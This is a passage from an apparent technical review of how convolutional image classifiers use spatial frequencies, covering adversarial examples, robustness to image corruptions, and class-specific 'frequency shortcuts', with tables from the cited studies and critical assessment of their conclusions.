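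Part of this disagreement comes from the measurements. Godfrey and colleagues average the sensitivity over all coefficients at a given distance from zero frequency, while Caro and colleagues add up the energy. There are many more high-frequency coefficients than low-frequency ones, so a network can be most sensitive to each individual low frequency and still have most of its total sensitivity at high ones. This doesn't explain why the two papers disagree about depth. Godfrey and colleagues find that depth brings a network closer to the spectrum of natural images, which is mostly low-frequency, whereas Caro and colleagues find that it makes narrow filters push a network more strongly towards high frequencies. Training networks of several depths and filter widths on both ordinary and high-pass images, and applying both measures to all of them, would help settle the matter.

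The explanations are compatible if each is taken as partial. Caro and colleagues found no difference between architectures on MNIST, which they attribute to the lack of useful high-frequency detail in handwritten digits, so convolution can't create a dependence on high frequencies regardless of the data. The data can't explain everything either, because changing the filter width changed the networks' spectra while the images stayed the same. Premise 4 holds as a claim that CNNs with narrow, shared filters pick up faint fine detail more readily than the other architectures in these tests, but not as a claim that CNNs prefer high frequencies to low ones. On natural photographs, CNNs start with the low frequencies, and how much they go on to use the high ones depends largely on how well those frequencies predict the label.

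## High frequencies, adversarial examples and image corruptions

Wang and colleagues' argument for premise 5 is that if a network's prediction depends on an image's high-frequency component, changing that component will change the prediction, and a person may not notice the change. High-frequency detail is faint in photographs, so a faint pattern can overwrite it. The same argument would explain why random noise, which also contains a lot of fine detail, lowers a network's accuracy.

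Attackers usually find such patterns using the network's gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the network's error, then shifts every pixel in that direction by the full amount allowed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack because it takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the limit after each one. Adversarial training usually means training the network on new PGD examples generated throughout the process.

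### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a more general version of the argument. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. With two classes, labelled $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

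$$\mathbb E\,[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the label, but small adversarial changes to the image can make it unreliable. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will learn non-robust features along with robust ones.

To test whether such features exist, the researchers chose a random target class for each CIFAR-10 training image and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then gave the image the target's label, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these seemingly mislabelled pictures classified 63.3 percent of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3 percent for one trained on the original set. In a second version, all images in each class received the same wrong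 label, so a network that learned to associate their visible content with the labels would misclassify ordinary images. The network trained on this set still classified 43.7 percent of test images correctly, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help to identify the classes in real photographs.

None of this mentions frequency, and a feature at any frequency can be fragile, depending on which perturbations $\Delta$ allows. Others linked fragile features to high frequencies. Haohan Wang's blog post proposes high-frequency signals as what the fragile features might be, and Yin and colleagues thought the two were probably related. The online essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains the theory using high-frequency patterns that people overlook. When commentators pointed out that networks can learn from high frequencies alone,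 Ilyas and his co-authors replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this was another way for models to learn from data that looks meaningless to people. They did not equate high-frequency features with fragile ones, and they allowed that some adversarial examples might have other causes.

Fragile features can also be meaningful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A person would use these fine details too.

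### Smoothing the first layer

Wang and colleagues looked for the connection inside the network. In adversarially trained CNNs, neighbouring weights in the first-layer filters tended to be similar, and smooth filters of this kind respond weakly to high frequencies. The researchers then smoothed the filters of finished networks directly, without retraining them, by adding to each weight a share $\rho$ of its eight neighbours:

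$$w_{i,j}\leftarrow w_{i,j}+\rho\sum_{(h,k)\in\mathcal N(i,j)}w_{h,k}.$$

They repeated the border weights to supply the missing neighbours at the edge of a filter. The following table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three limits on the change to any pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1).

| Network | No attack | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.06 | PGD, 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
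| Ordinary, $\rho=0.25$ | 74.3 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary, $\rho=1$ | 63.1 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7 | 40.3 | 13.8 | 3.8 |
| Adversarially trained, $\rho=1$ | 63.8 | 33.7 | 17.5 | 13.1 |

Full smoothing lowered the ordinary network's normal accuracy by 22 points, and its accuracy under the weakest of these attacks was 8.6 percent, still below the 10 percent expected from guessing. The adversarially trained network reached 40.3 percent under the same attack. Wang and colleagues point out that the smoothed ordinary network beats the adversarially trained one at an attack strength of 0.09, but both are below chance at that strength.

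The method also changes the scale of the filters, because the formula does not divide by the number of weights it adds together. At $\rho=1$, a uniform filter becomes nine times stronger. The later layers then receive signals of a different size from those they were trained on, which may explain some of the lost accuracy and perhaps some of the gain under attack.

According to the blog post, two other ways of smoothing filters, including a penalty during training, also helped only marginally. Wang concluded that robust networks tend to have smooth filters, but smooth filters do not make a network robust. Filtering the high frequencies out of the input images stopped most attacks, but Wang added that this works by masking the gradient. The attack can no longer calculate a useful direction, but images that fool the network may still exist.

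### Fourier heat maps and corrupted images

Yin and colleagues tested networks one frequency at a time. For each position $(i,j)$ in the spectrum, they took a single wave $U_{i,j}$ and added it to or subtracted it from every test image at a fixed strength $v$:

$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j},\qquad \|U_{i,j}\|_2=1,\quad r=\pm1\text{ at random}.$$

A Fourier heat map plots the error rate at every position. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors for waves at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with added Gaussian noise (a random change to each pixel) both made the network much more resistant to high-frequency waves but slightly less resistant to the lowest ones.

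This pattern matched the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with simulated damage such as noise, blur and fog at five levels of severity. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over the five levels, for five kinds of damage and for all of them together.

| Training | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Glass blur | Fog | Low contrast | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
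| Ordinary | 68 | 54 | 57 | 90 | 82 | 77 |
| Gaussian noise | 92 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 57 | 83 |
| Adversarial | 83 | 69 | 80 | 73 | 77 | 81 |
| AutoAugment | 78 | 86 | 76 | 95 | 95 | 86 |

Fog and low contrast mainly alter low frequencies, while noise has far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Gaussian noise and adversarial training both helped with noise and most kinds of blur, and both hurt accuracy in fog and at low contrast. AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mixture of image transformations, improved accuracy on all but one corruption, so the trade-off is avoidable. (The researchers removed its brightness and contrast transformations first, because the test includes those.)

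Krishnamachari and colleagues found an even larger loss on 25 ImageNet classes, where adversarial training cut accuracy in light fog from 44.6 to 13.7 percent. But a network trained with their penalty on sensitivity to higher frequencies, at the stronger of two settings, scored 46.7 percent in fog, slightly better than the ordinary network. At low contrast it scored 46.6 percent, against 40.9 for the ordinary network and 18.5 for the adversarially trained one, so favouring low frequencies is not enough to make a network fail in fog. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes in brightness, and a low-contrast picture contains only small changes. Lowering the contrast weakens every frequency by the same proportion, so the change to the image is mostly low-frequency only because the photograph is.

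Another experiment by Yin and colleagues counts against an explanation based on frequency alone. They trained a network on images containing random noise with the same average spectrum as the simulated fog. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 percent. The random noise lacked fog's spatial structure, which depends on the phases of its waves as well as their amplitudes.

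### Equal noise and unequal signals

The waves added to make a heat map all have the same strength, but the waves that make up a photograph differ greatly in strength. If amplitude falls as $1/f$, the photograph's wave at 16 cycles is an eighth as strong as its wave at 2 cycles, so the same perturbation is eight times as strong relative to the signal at 16 cycles as at 2. Yin and colleagues used waves with a norm of 4 on CIFAR-10. In an idealized 32-pixel image with a $1/f$ spectrum and a standard deviation of 0.2, such a wave is about 4 times as strong as the image's own wave at 2 cycles and about 32 times as strong as its wave at 16 cycles.

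The definitions that Ilyas and colleagues gave make it possible to calculate the effect for a very simple feature, the strength of a single wave. Let $u_k$ be a wave of $k$ cycles with norm 1, and let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of its strength across the dataset. After subtracting the average image, the feature is $f_k(x)=\langle u_k,x\rangle/\sigma_k$. If an attacker can change the image by a Euclidean distance of at most $\epsilon$, the worst case is a change directly along the wave, so

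$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}y f_k(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb E\,[\,y f_k(x)\,]-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma_k}.$$

Suppose waves of 2 and 16 cycles predict the label equally well. Since $\sigma_{16}=\sigma_2/8$, an attacker can cancel the 16-cycle feature with an eighth of the perturbation needed for the 2-cycle feature.

This supports part of premise 5, because predictive features at high frequencies are naturally fragile. It is another reason not to treat sensitivity as a measure of reliance, since a network that depended equally on both waves would look much more vulnerable at 16 cycles. A heat map would indicate reliance better if each added wave's strength were proportional to that frequency's typical strength in photographs.

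### Low frequencies in robust networks

If high-frequency features are easy to overwrite, networks that resist attacks should depend on them less. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, using hybrid images that combine the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of a picture from another class. They raised the cutoff between the two until the network was equally likely to choose either class. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images reached this point at about 8.4 cycles. A second ResNet-18, which had also learned to represent images in a way that resembled recordings from mouse visual cortex, reached it at about 5.9 cycles, so it gave more weight to low frequencies. Fooling it also took larger perturbations. The smallest that succeeded averaged 3.1 grey levels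 out of 255, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary network.

The researchers then compared ordinary colour CIFAR-10 networks with others built to withstand attacks or corruptions. All the robust networks gave more weight to low frequencies in hybrid images than the ordinary ones did, and the perturbations that fooled them had more of their energy at low frequencies. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, a related study of individual units within networks, reports that robust networks' preferred frequencies are closer to those of neurons in the macaque primary visual cortex.

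These are correlations, and adversarial training also has other effects. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) found, for example, that it makes CNNs rely less on texture and more on shape. Li and colleagues therefore also changed the frequencies directly by training a ResNet-18 behind a fixed Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. They could calculate the attacks' gradients through the blur, which reduces the concern about gradient masking, and the network was still more robust than an ordinary one to both attacks and corruptions. Stronger blurring eventually reduced accuracy on corrupted images.

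Tests on small images also suggest that adversarial training reduces reliance on high frequencies. The low-pass test by Krishnamachari and colleagues reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 18.6 percent accuracy, while an adversarially trained one still scored 67.5 percent. On larger photographs from 25 ImageNet classes, though, the two networks scored almost the same, at 54.3 and 54.2 percent with a cutoff of $r=20$. Li and colleagues also found a weaker link between reliance on low frequencies and robustness on ImageNet. Adversarially trained networks still gave more weight to low frequencies, but they did worse than an ordinary network on corrupted images, perhaps because they were already much less accurate on clean ones.

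### Attacks at low frequencies

Adversarial attacks can succeed without disturbing high frequencies. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested attacks restricted to low frequencies on ImageNet networks. They expressed each perturbation as a sum of cosine waves and, in one setting, kept only the lowest 128 by 128 of the 299 by 299 components, about 18 percent. Their targets included the four best defences from a 2017 competition, each of which processed the image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Low-frequency attacks fooled the adversarially trained network about as easily as an undefended one, and the winning defence's denoising step gave no extra protection.

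The low frequencies themselves mattered, as well as the smaller number of components to search. Attacks restricted to middle, high or randomly chosen components were less successful than those restricted to low ones, even against an undefended network. But that network was easiest to fool when the attack could use all frequencies. Low-frequency attacks were therefore most useful against networks whose training had already protected them from ordinary perturbations.

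However, people could notice low-frequency perturbations at the competition's limit of 16 grey levels. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) used a limit of 4 levels on ImageNet and judged such perturbations imperceptible in large images, though they presented example pictures rather than tests with observers.

Sharma and colleagues did not find the same advantage on CIFAR-10, and Maiya and colleagues found a more general difference between datasets when they attacked ResNet-18 networks one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against an ordinary network, and low-frequency attacks worked best after adversarial training. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller collection of 64-pixel images, networks were most vulnerable at low to middle frequencies both before and after adversarial training. The gradients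 of a VGG-16 network, and of networks trained on shrunken photographs, differed between datasets in the same way. The researchers concluded that the frequencies of adversarial examples depend on the dataset and are not inherently high or low.

Their training experiments fit this conclusion. They deleted 90 percent of the components in the lowest quarter of the spectrum during training, then tested the networks on normal images. Accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. They also found that adversarial training with low-frequency perturbations protects a network against low-frequency attacks, and presented this as a correction to Yin and colleagues. The two results are compatible, since the network that Yin and colleagues trained on fog-like noise also became more resistant to low-frequency waves and failed only on fog.

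Later work gives the network a larger role. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that CIFAR-10 networks are vulnerable at both low and high frequencies, and TinyImageNet networks mainly at low ones. But it also reports that the perturbations depend on which frequencies a particular network favours. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that the middle and high frequencies of adversarial examples account for most of the harm to CNNs, while vision transformers are more sensitive to the low and middle ones. This agrees with the difference between architectures that Caro and colleagues found.

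Even for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, adversarial perturbations are high-frequency only in comparison with photographs. Yin and colleagues found that the energy of PGD perturbations was spread about evenly over the spectrum. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that on greyscale CIFAR-10, half the power of the perturbations that fooled their ordinary network lay below about 14 cycles. For completely random noise, the halfway point would be about 13. The attack method can also add high frequencies. Maiya and colleagues note that PGD commonly keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, which turns some low-frequency information into high-frequency information.

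### Attacks that exploit no feature

All these results concern which features an attack disturbs, but some attacks may not disturb any. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one trained network. To detect bugs, the researchers trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. If a perturbation changes a pattern that predicts the class, it should affect the copies' output too. They measured how much the copies' average output changed and divided this by the typical difference in output between real images of the two classes. A score near 0 indicates a bug, and a score of 1 means that the perturbation changed the output as much as replacing a real image of one class with a real image of the other typically would.

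The share of bugs fell sharply as the attack's limit rose. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64 percent of successful attacks limited to 1 grey level scored below 0.1, the cutoff for bugs. The share fell to 40 percent at 3 levels, 15 percent at 5 and 0.2 percent at 8, the most common limit for this dataset. The cutoff is arbitrary, and the researchers think that bugs and feature-based attacks lie on a continuum.

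They also repeated the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues and got similar results, with 62.0 percent accuracy for random target classes and 33.4 percent for fixed ones. When they designed the perturbations to fool one network but not its copies, the accuracy of newly trained networks dropped to 11.3 and 7.8 percent, about the level of guessing. These perturbations contained almost nothing that a new network could use to recognise real photographs.

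Another result from 2019 replicated less well. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses, and found that ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. In the replication, such a network scored 42.2 percent against attacks of 3 grey levels but only 2.0 percent at 8 levels, where adversarial training gave 61.6 percent. Most of the successful attacks at 8 levels changed predictive features, so the network had learned fragile features again from images meant to exclude them. Crawford and colleagues suggest that sturdy features are partly made up of fragile ones, in which case editing the training images alone could not remove the fragile ones.

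The researchers did not measure the bugs' spatial frequencies. Some bugs may well consist of fine detail, but they exploit no pattern that predicts the class, so a CNN's use of informative high frequencies cannot explain them. This limits premise 5 most for the smallest perturbations, which are also the hardest for people to see.

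## Small frequency sets tied to single classes

A network might recognise zebras by a few scattered frequencies and ships by a few others. A test that removes the same whole bands from every class and averages the results over classes would miss both sets. Since 2022, a group at the University of Twente in the Netherlands has searched for such sets one class at a time. The group calls them frequency shortcuts, and they can include low, middle and high frequencies. The question is now how few frequencies a network needs to recognise a class, rather than which end of the spectrum it favours.

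The group's first paper on the subject, *Frequency Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, reports that the sets often correspond to textures. Its algorithm deleted frequencies one at a time. Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023) explain in *DFM-X* that the algorithm restored a frequency if deleting it lowered accuracy by more than a fixed threshold, and otherwise left it out for the rest of the search. The result depended heavily on the order of deletion, because a frequency can seem dispensable or essential depending on which others have already been deleted.

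### Comparing the spectra of classes

Shunxin Wang and colleagues began their 2023 study by looking for differences between classes in the images themselves. They used ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes such as zebra, Siamese cat and container ship. For each class $c$, they averaged the amplitude at every frequency over the class's images $X^c$, then compared the classes in pairs:

$$E_c(u,v)=\frac{1}{|X^c|}\sum_{x\in X^c}|F_x(u,v)|,\qquad \mathrm{ADCS}^{c_i}(u,v)=\sum_{j\ne i}\operatorname{sign}\big(E_{c_i}(u,v)-E_{c_j}(u,v)\big).$$

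The accumulative difference of class-wise average spectrum (ADCS) compares the energy of a class $c_i$ at a given frequency with that of every other class. The score goes up by 1 for each class with less energy than $c_i$ and down by 1 for each class with more, so with ten classes it runs from −9 to 9. Zebras scored high at middle and high frequencies, and hummingbirds scored low almost everywhere. A ResNet-18 learned to recognize these two classes sooner than most of the others, which fits the group's results on artificial images, where networks first learned the class with the most distinctive spectrum.

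ADCS is a rough guide. Taking the sign discards the size of the difference, so a class that is slightly stronger scores the same as one that is ten times stronger. It also compares averages, and two classes with different averages can still overlap almost completely. The researchers caution against using it to predict which class a network will learn first. It doesn't predict shortcuts well either, since their later tests found no clear shortcut for hummingbirds.

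He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, offer a theoretical reason why networks might latch on to a few frequencies. They borrow an equation that Pinson and colleagues derived for linear CNNs. Stack the average image of each class into a matrix, and use the singular value decomposition to split it into patterns $\phi^\alpha$ with strengths $s_\alpha$. Let $a_\alpha$ be the strength of the same pattern in the network's current predictions, and let $\hat r_j$ be a filter's Fourier coefficient at frequency $j$. Then, for a constant $c$,

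$$\frac{d|\hat r_j|^2}{dt}=c\,|\hat r_j|^2\,|\hat\phi^\alpha_j|\,(s_\alpha-a_\alpha).$$

The filter's response grows fastest at the frequencies that dominate the class averages, and stops growing once the predictions reproduce the pattern. This could explain a shortcut based on the pale sky behind airliners, but it explains one based on zebra stripes less well. Stripes fall in different places in different photographs, so they largely cancel out in the average zebra image. They appear in ADCS only because it averages amplitudes and ignores phase.

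### Dominant frequency maps

Shunxin Wang and colleagues tested which frequencies a trained network needs for a class by removing each frequency separately from all colour channels of that class's images and recording how much the network's loss rose. They ranked the frequencies by this increase and used the top 5 percent to form the class's dominant frequency map (DFM), a mask that removes all other frequencies.

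They then filtered the whole test set with the map and calculated two rates. The true positive rate is the share of the class's own images that the network still classifies correctly, and the false positive rate is the share of other images that it now assigns to the class. The researchers treated high values of both as the sign of a frequency shortcut, reasoning that if the same few frequencies make the network classify images of trucks and frogs as zebras, it must associate those frequencies with zebras.

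An ordinary ResNet-18 recognised 96 percent of zebras in whole images. Through the zebra map, it recognised 80 percent and also classified 12 percent of other images as zebras. With 50 test images per class, the map results amount to 40 zebras and 53 other images. The strongest case was a ResNet-18 trained with stylized images, in which a program had replaced the original textures to make the network rely on shape. Through its Siamese-cat map, it recognised 98 percent of Siamese cats and also classified 55 percent of all other images as Siamese cats.

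The researchers also tried maps with the top 1 and top 10 percent of frequencies. Each entry in the following table gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate, in percent. AugMix is a training method that blends several altered copies of each image.

| Network and class | Top 1% | Top 5% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, zebra | 38 / 8 | 80 / 12 | 90 / 12 |
| ResNet-18, container ship | 40 / 15 | 54 / 19 | 84 / 23 |
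| ResNet-18, Siamese cat | 84 / 11 | 80 / 4 | 92 / 6 |
| ResNet-18 with stylized images, Siamese cat | 88 / 42 | 98 / 55 | 88 / 10 |
| ResNet-18 with stylized images, ox | 74 / 40 | 6 / 5 | 94 / 39 |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix, container ship | 94 / 64 | 88 / 24 | 90 / 20 |
| VGG-16, ox | 76 / 36 | 22 / 15 | 10 / 11 |

The group concluded from the 5 percent maps that the ordinary ResNet-18 had shortcuts for zebras and container ships. It did not list the Siamese cat, although the network recognised 80 percent of the cats through their map and mistook only 4 percent of other images for them. Requiring a high false positive rate thus excludes a class that a few frequencies identify very well.

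The ox results for the network trained with stylized images are hard to reconcile with a stable shortcut. All three maps come from one ranking, so each larger map contains the smaller ones. The network recognised 74 percent of oxen from the top 1 percent of frequencies, 6 percent once the next most important ones were added, and 94 percent when the map doubled again. If it recognised oxen mainly by the first set, adding more frequencies should not have nearly eliminated the correct answers. More likely, its answers to such heavily filtered images are erratic.

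The frequencies the maps preserve vary by class. For the Siamese cat they are mostly low frequencies, which the group interprets as shape, and for the zebra they correspond to texture. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports networks that rely on a few low-frequency components even where the class depends on texture. The 1 percent maps, however, consist largely of frequencies that correspond to horizontal and vertical lines. Photographs have a lot of energy at these frequencies, partly because the Fourier transform treats opposite edges of an image as neighbours, which creates a sharp jump wherever they don't match. Removing a strong frequency changes an image more than removing a weak one, so ranking frequencies by loss may partly reflect their energy.

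The shortcuts differed across networks and training methods. By the group's criteria, ResNet-50 had shortcuts for airliners and container ships, and VGG-16 had them for container ships. AutoAugment and AugMix both weakened the zebra shortcut, but AutoAugment weakened the container-ship shortcut while AugMix strengthened it.

### Maps transferred to a transformer

The group also trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-10 and tested it with maps from the ResNet-18 trained on stylized images. The transformer recognised 82 percent of cats through the Siamese-cat map, with 22 percent false positives, and 92 percent of ships through the container-ship map, with 25 percent false positives. The researchers concluded that shortcuts come from the data and can transfer between architectures.

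The cat result fits that conclusion, but the ship result doesn't. The ResNet-18 that supplied the ship map recognised only 6 percent of ships through it, so it had no ship shortcut to transfer. The transformer was more accurate than the ResNet-18 through eight of the ten maps, including those for zebra (46 percent against 6) and trailer truck (60 against 10). A simpler explanation for most of these results is that the transformer handles missing frequencies better, whichever network the mask came from.

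### Horses, cats and fishing boats

A frequency shortcut matters in practice if it causes errors on new kinds of images. To test this, Shunxin Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-SCT (for "shortcut tests"), which has ten classes of 70 images each. The images come in seven styles, including cartoons, paintings, sculptures and toys. Each class resembles one in ImageNet-10 and takes its label, so a tabby cat should be classified as "Siamese cat" and a fishing vessel as "container ship". Horses are labelled "zebra" because they have a similar shape but no stripes.

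The ordinary ResNet-18 labelled 2 of the 70 horses (3 percent) as zebras, compared with an average of 37 percent correct over all ten classes. The researchers inferred that relying on stripes had kept it from learning the animal's shape, and that shortcuts can give a false impression of good generalization when new images contain the same cue, as those of fishing vessels do. If so, networks with a strong zebra shortcut should do worse on horses than networks without one, and networks with a strong container-ship shortcut should do better on fishing vessels. The next table compares these results, in percent. The zebra and container-ship columns give true positive rates on images filtered through the 5 percent maps, and the other columns give results on unfiltered ImageNet-SCT images.

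| Network | Zebras, filtered | Horses | Container ships, filtered | Fishing vessels | All SCT classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80 | 3 | 54 | 43 | 37 |
| ResNet-18, AutoAugment | 26 | 0 | 18 | 40 | 42 |
| ResNet-18, AugMix | 16 | 3 | 88 | 41 | 40 |
| ResNet-18, stylized images | 6 | 0 | 6 | 64 | 49 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 6 | 70 | 44 | 37 |
| VGG-16 | 6 | 3 | 70 | 53 | 42 |

Neither prediction holds. Every network failed on horses, even those that recognised hardly any zebras through the map. The network with the weakest container-ship shortcut did best on fishing vessels. Tabby cats scored above average only with the network trained on stylized images, and then only slightly, though the researchers describe them as scoring above average.

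A more basic problem with the horse test is that horses lack stripes, which are the most reliable way to tell them from zebras. A network that has learned this correctly should be less likely to classify a plain brown animal as a zebra. ImageNet-10 also includes an ox class, which is a reasonable choice for a large unstriped animal when there is no horse class. A low score may mean only that the network relies on stripes to identify zebras, as most people do.

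A small demonstration in the same paper is better evidence that stripes alone can be enough for a network to predict "zebra". A network confidently classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra, and blending that picture with one of a horse made the network more confident in "zebra" than it was for the horse picture alone. The pictures were unfiltered, so missing frequencies can't explain these predictions, but the demonstration used only one person and one horse.

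### A hierarchical search on ImageNet

Testing frequencies one at a time is slow on large photographs. A 224-pixel image has 50,176 Fourier coefficients, or about half that many mirrored pairs, and a thousand classes with 50 images each would need a fresh test of every image for each pair. Single deletions also miss frequencies that matter only in combination. In 2025 Shunxin Wang and colleagues replaced the method with a hierarchical search that tests whole sets of frequencies:

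1. Divide the spectrum into a grid of 4 by 4 patches. Generate several hundred random masks, each of which keeps 60 percent of the patches.
2. Filter each class's images with the masks, and keep the mask that gives the lowest loss for that class.
3. Halve the width of the patches and sample 60 percent of them within the mask just chosen. Repeat until the last stage.

About 22 percent of the frequencies remain after three stages, 13 percent after four, 8 percent after five and 5 percent after six. For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues generated 500 masks at each of the first three stages, 1,000 at each of the next two and 2,000 at the sixth. One run took around nine days, and they ran the search three times per network with different random seeds. With 70 masks instead of 15,000, the search on CIFAR-10, which needs only four stages, still recovered most of the shortcuts found at low thresholds.

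The new search reversed some of the earlier findings. In 2023 the group reported that ResNet-50 was less prone to the zebra shortcut than ResNet-18, because ResNet-50 recognised only 16 percent of zebras through the group's map. With the mask from the hierarchical search, it recognised 78 percent. Its recognition rate rose from 0 to 76 percent for oxen and from 54 to 100 percent for airliners. A low score under the 2023 method can therefore mean that the method missed a set of frequencies the network could use.

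The group also changed the criterion so that a class counts as having a shortcut if the true positive rate through its mask reaches a threshold $t$, regardless of false positives. The table shows how many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes met this criterion with the six-stage masks in four networks. CCT, the compact convolutional transformer, applies convolutions to the image before attention.

| Network | $t=0.1$ | $t=0.3$ | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.7$ | $t=0.9$ |
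|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 116 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 149 | 33 | 5 | 1 |
| Vision transformer | 520 | 183 | 54 | 7 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 408 | 142 | 34 | 3 |

Strong shortcuts are rare by this count. Between 2 and 14 percent of classes reach a true positive rate of 0.5, and the researchers call classes that reach 0.9 uncommon. With the three-stage masks, 642 classes reach 0.5 for ResNet-18 and 890 for CCT. But the researchers found that these masked images, which keep 22 percent of their frequencies, looked almost the same as the originals, so recognising them is weak evidence that a network is using a shortcut.

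### Accuracy on changed images

The Twente group then compared classes above and below the threshold on several altered versions of ImageNet. The classes with shortcuts did better on a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, on ImageNet-C (the ImageNet counterpart of CIFAR-10-C) and under FGSM attacks. They did worse on ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, paintings and other renditions. On ImageNet-S, a set of black-and-white sketches, their accuracy with the three-stage masks also fell more sharply than that of other classes, though it stayed slightly higher at low thresholds. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of these shortcuts involve colour, which the sketches lack. They explain the whole pattern by proposing that shortcuts help when the changed images preserve texture and hurt when they don't.

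How the classes were selected could explain much of this pattern. A class that a network can recognise from 5 percent of its frequencies is probably easy, with little variation between its photographs or a very distinctive appearance. Accuracy on easy classes should hold up better under noise and attacks whether or not the network takes a shortcut. It also starts higher, so it can drop more when drawings replace the photographs. The worse results on renditions are harder to explain this way, at least where accuracy on the shortcut classes falls below accuracy on the others. Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing classes with the same accuracy on whole photographs.

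CCT also fits poorly with the view that these shortcuts do harm. It has by far the most of them, more than four times as many as ResNet-50 at $t=0.5$, yet Wang and colleagues found it more robust than ResNet-50, which has similar accuracy on ordinary images. Perhaps the criterion partly measures robustness, because a network that still classifies an image correctly with 95 percent of its frequencies removed has withstood severe image damage.

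The "window screen" class shows how hard the filtered results are to interpret. The network classified 66 percent of the whole images correctly and 94 percent of the filtered ones. If it had been relying on the selected frequencies all along, the rest of the spectrum must have caused it to misclassify many of the whole images. The mask might also have supplied part of the cue. Keeping only a scattered set of frequencies is equivalent to convolving the image with a fixed pattern, which tends to add regular ripples that could resemble a wire mesh. In that case the network would also label many filtered images of other classes as window screens, but the 2025 criterion doesn't count those errors.

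The CIFAR-10 networks behaved similarly when the group tested them on ImageNet-10 pictures shrunk to 32 pixels. After filtering, a ResNet-34 recognised 90 percent of hummingbirds as birds, up from 64 percent. Such increases show that the selected frequencies can trigger a classification, but the network evidently processed the whole images differently.

### Whether the network needs the selected frequencies

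A mask that preserves accuracy identifies one set of frequencies that is enough for the network, but there may be many other such sets. If a class has two redundant cues, such as stripes and a mane, a search that finds the stripes does not show whether the network needs them. The complementary test is to remove the selected frequencies and keep the rest. Neither the 2023 study nor the 2025 study reports the result of removing a whole map.

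Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, did run that test. They trained VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, on greyscale photographs from five ImageNet classes. Then they froze the network $\Phi$ and learned a mask $M$ that multiplies the Fourier coefficients of an image $x$ to give a filtered image $\bar x$. With $\mathcal L$ as the classification loss, they minimised

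$$\sum_x e^{[\mathcal L(\Phi(\bar x),y)-\mathcal L(\Phi(x),y)]^2}+\lambda\|M\|_1.$$

The last term pushes the mask towards keeping as little as possible. The first term squares the change in loss, so it penalises a mask for making the network more accurate as well as less accurate. It would therefore penalise a jump like the one for window screens, which the Twente search rewards.

Learning a separate mask for each image produced masks that kept very few frequencies, and these differed by class. The filtered images looked like meaningless texture to people, but the network's accuracy did not change. When the images contained only the remaining frequencies, people could still recognise them, but the network's accuracy dropped by about 45 percent. The network therefore depended partly on the selected frequencies, though it still classified many images correctly without them.

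However, a mask fitted to a single image and its correct label can steer the network towards that label by adjusting thousands of coefficients, much as an adversarial attack steers it away. Karantzas and colleagues also restored the network's accuracy on adversarial images by filtering them with the masks of the original images, but the same concern applies because those masks already contained information about the correct labels.

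### Default answers and the best of many masks

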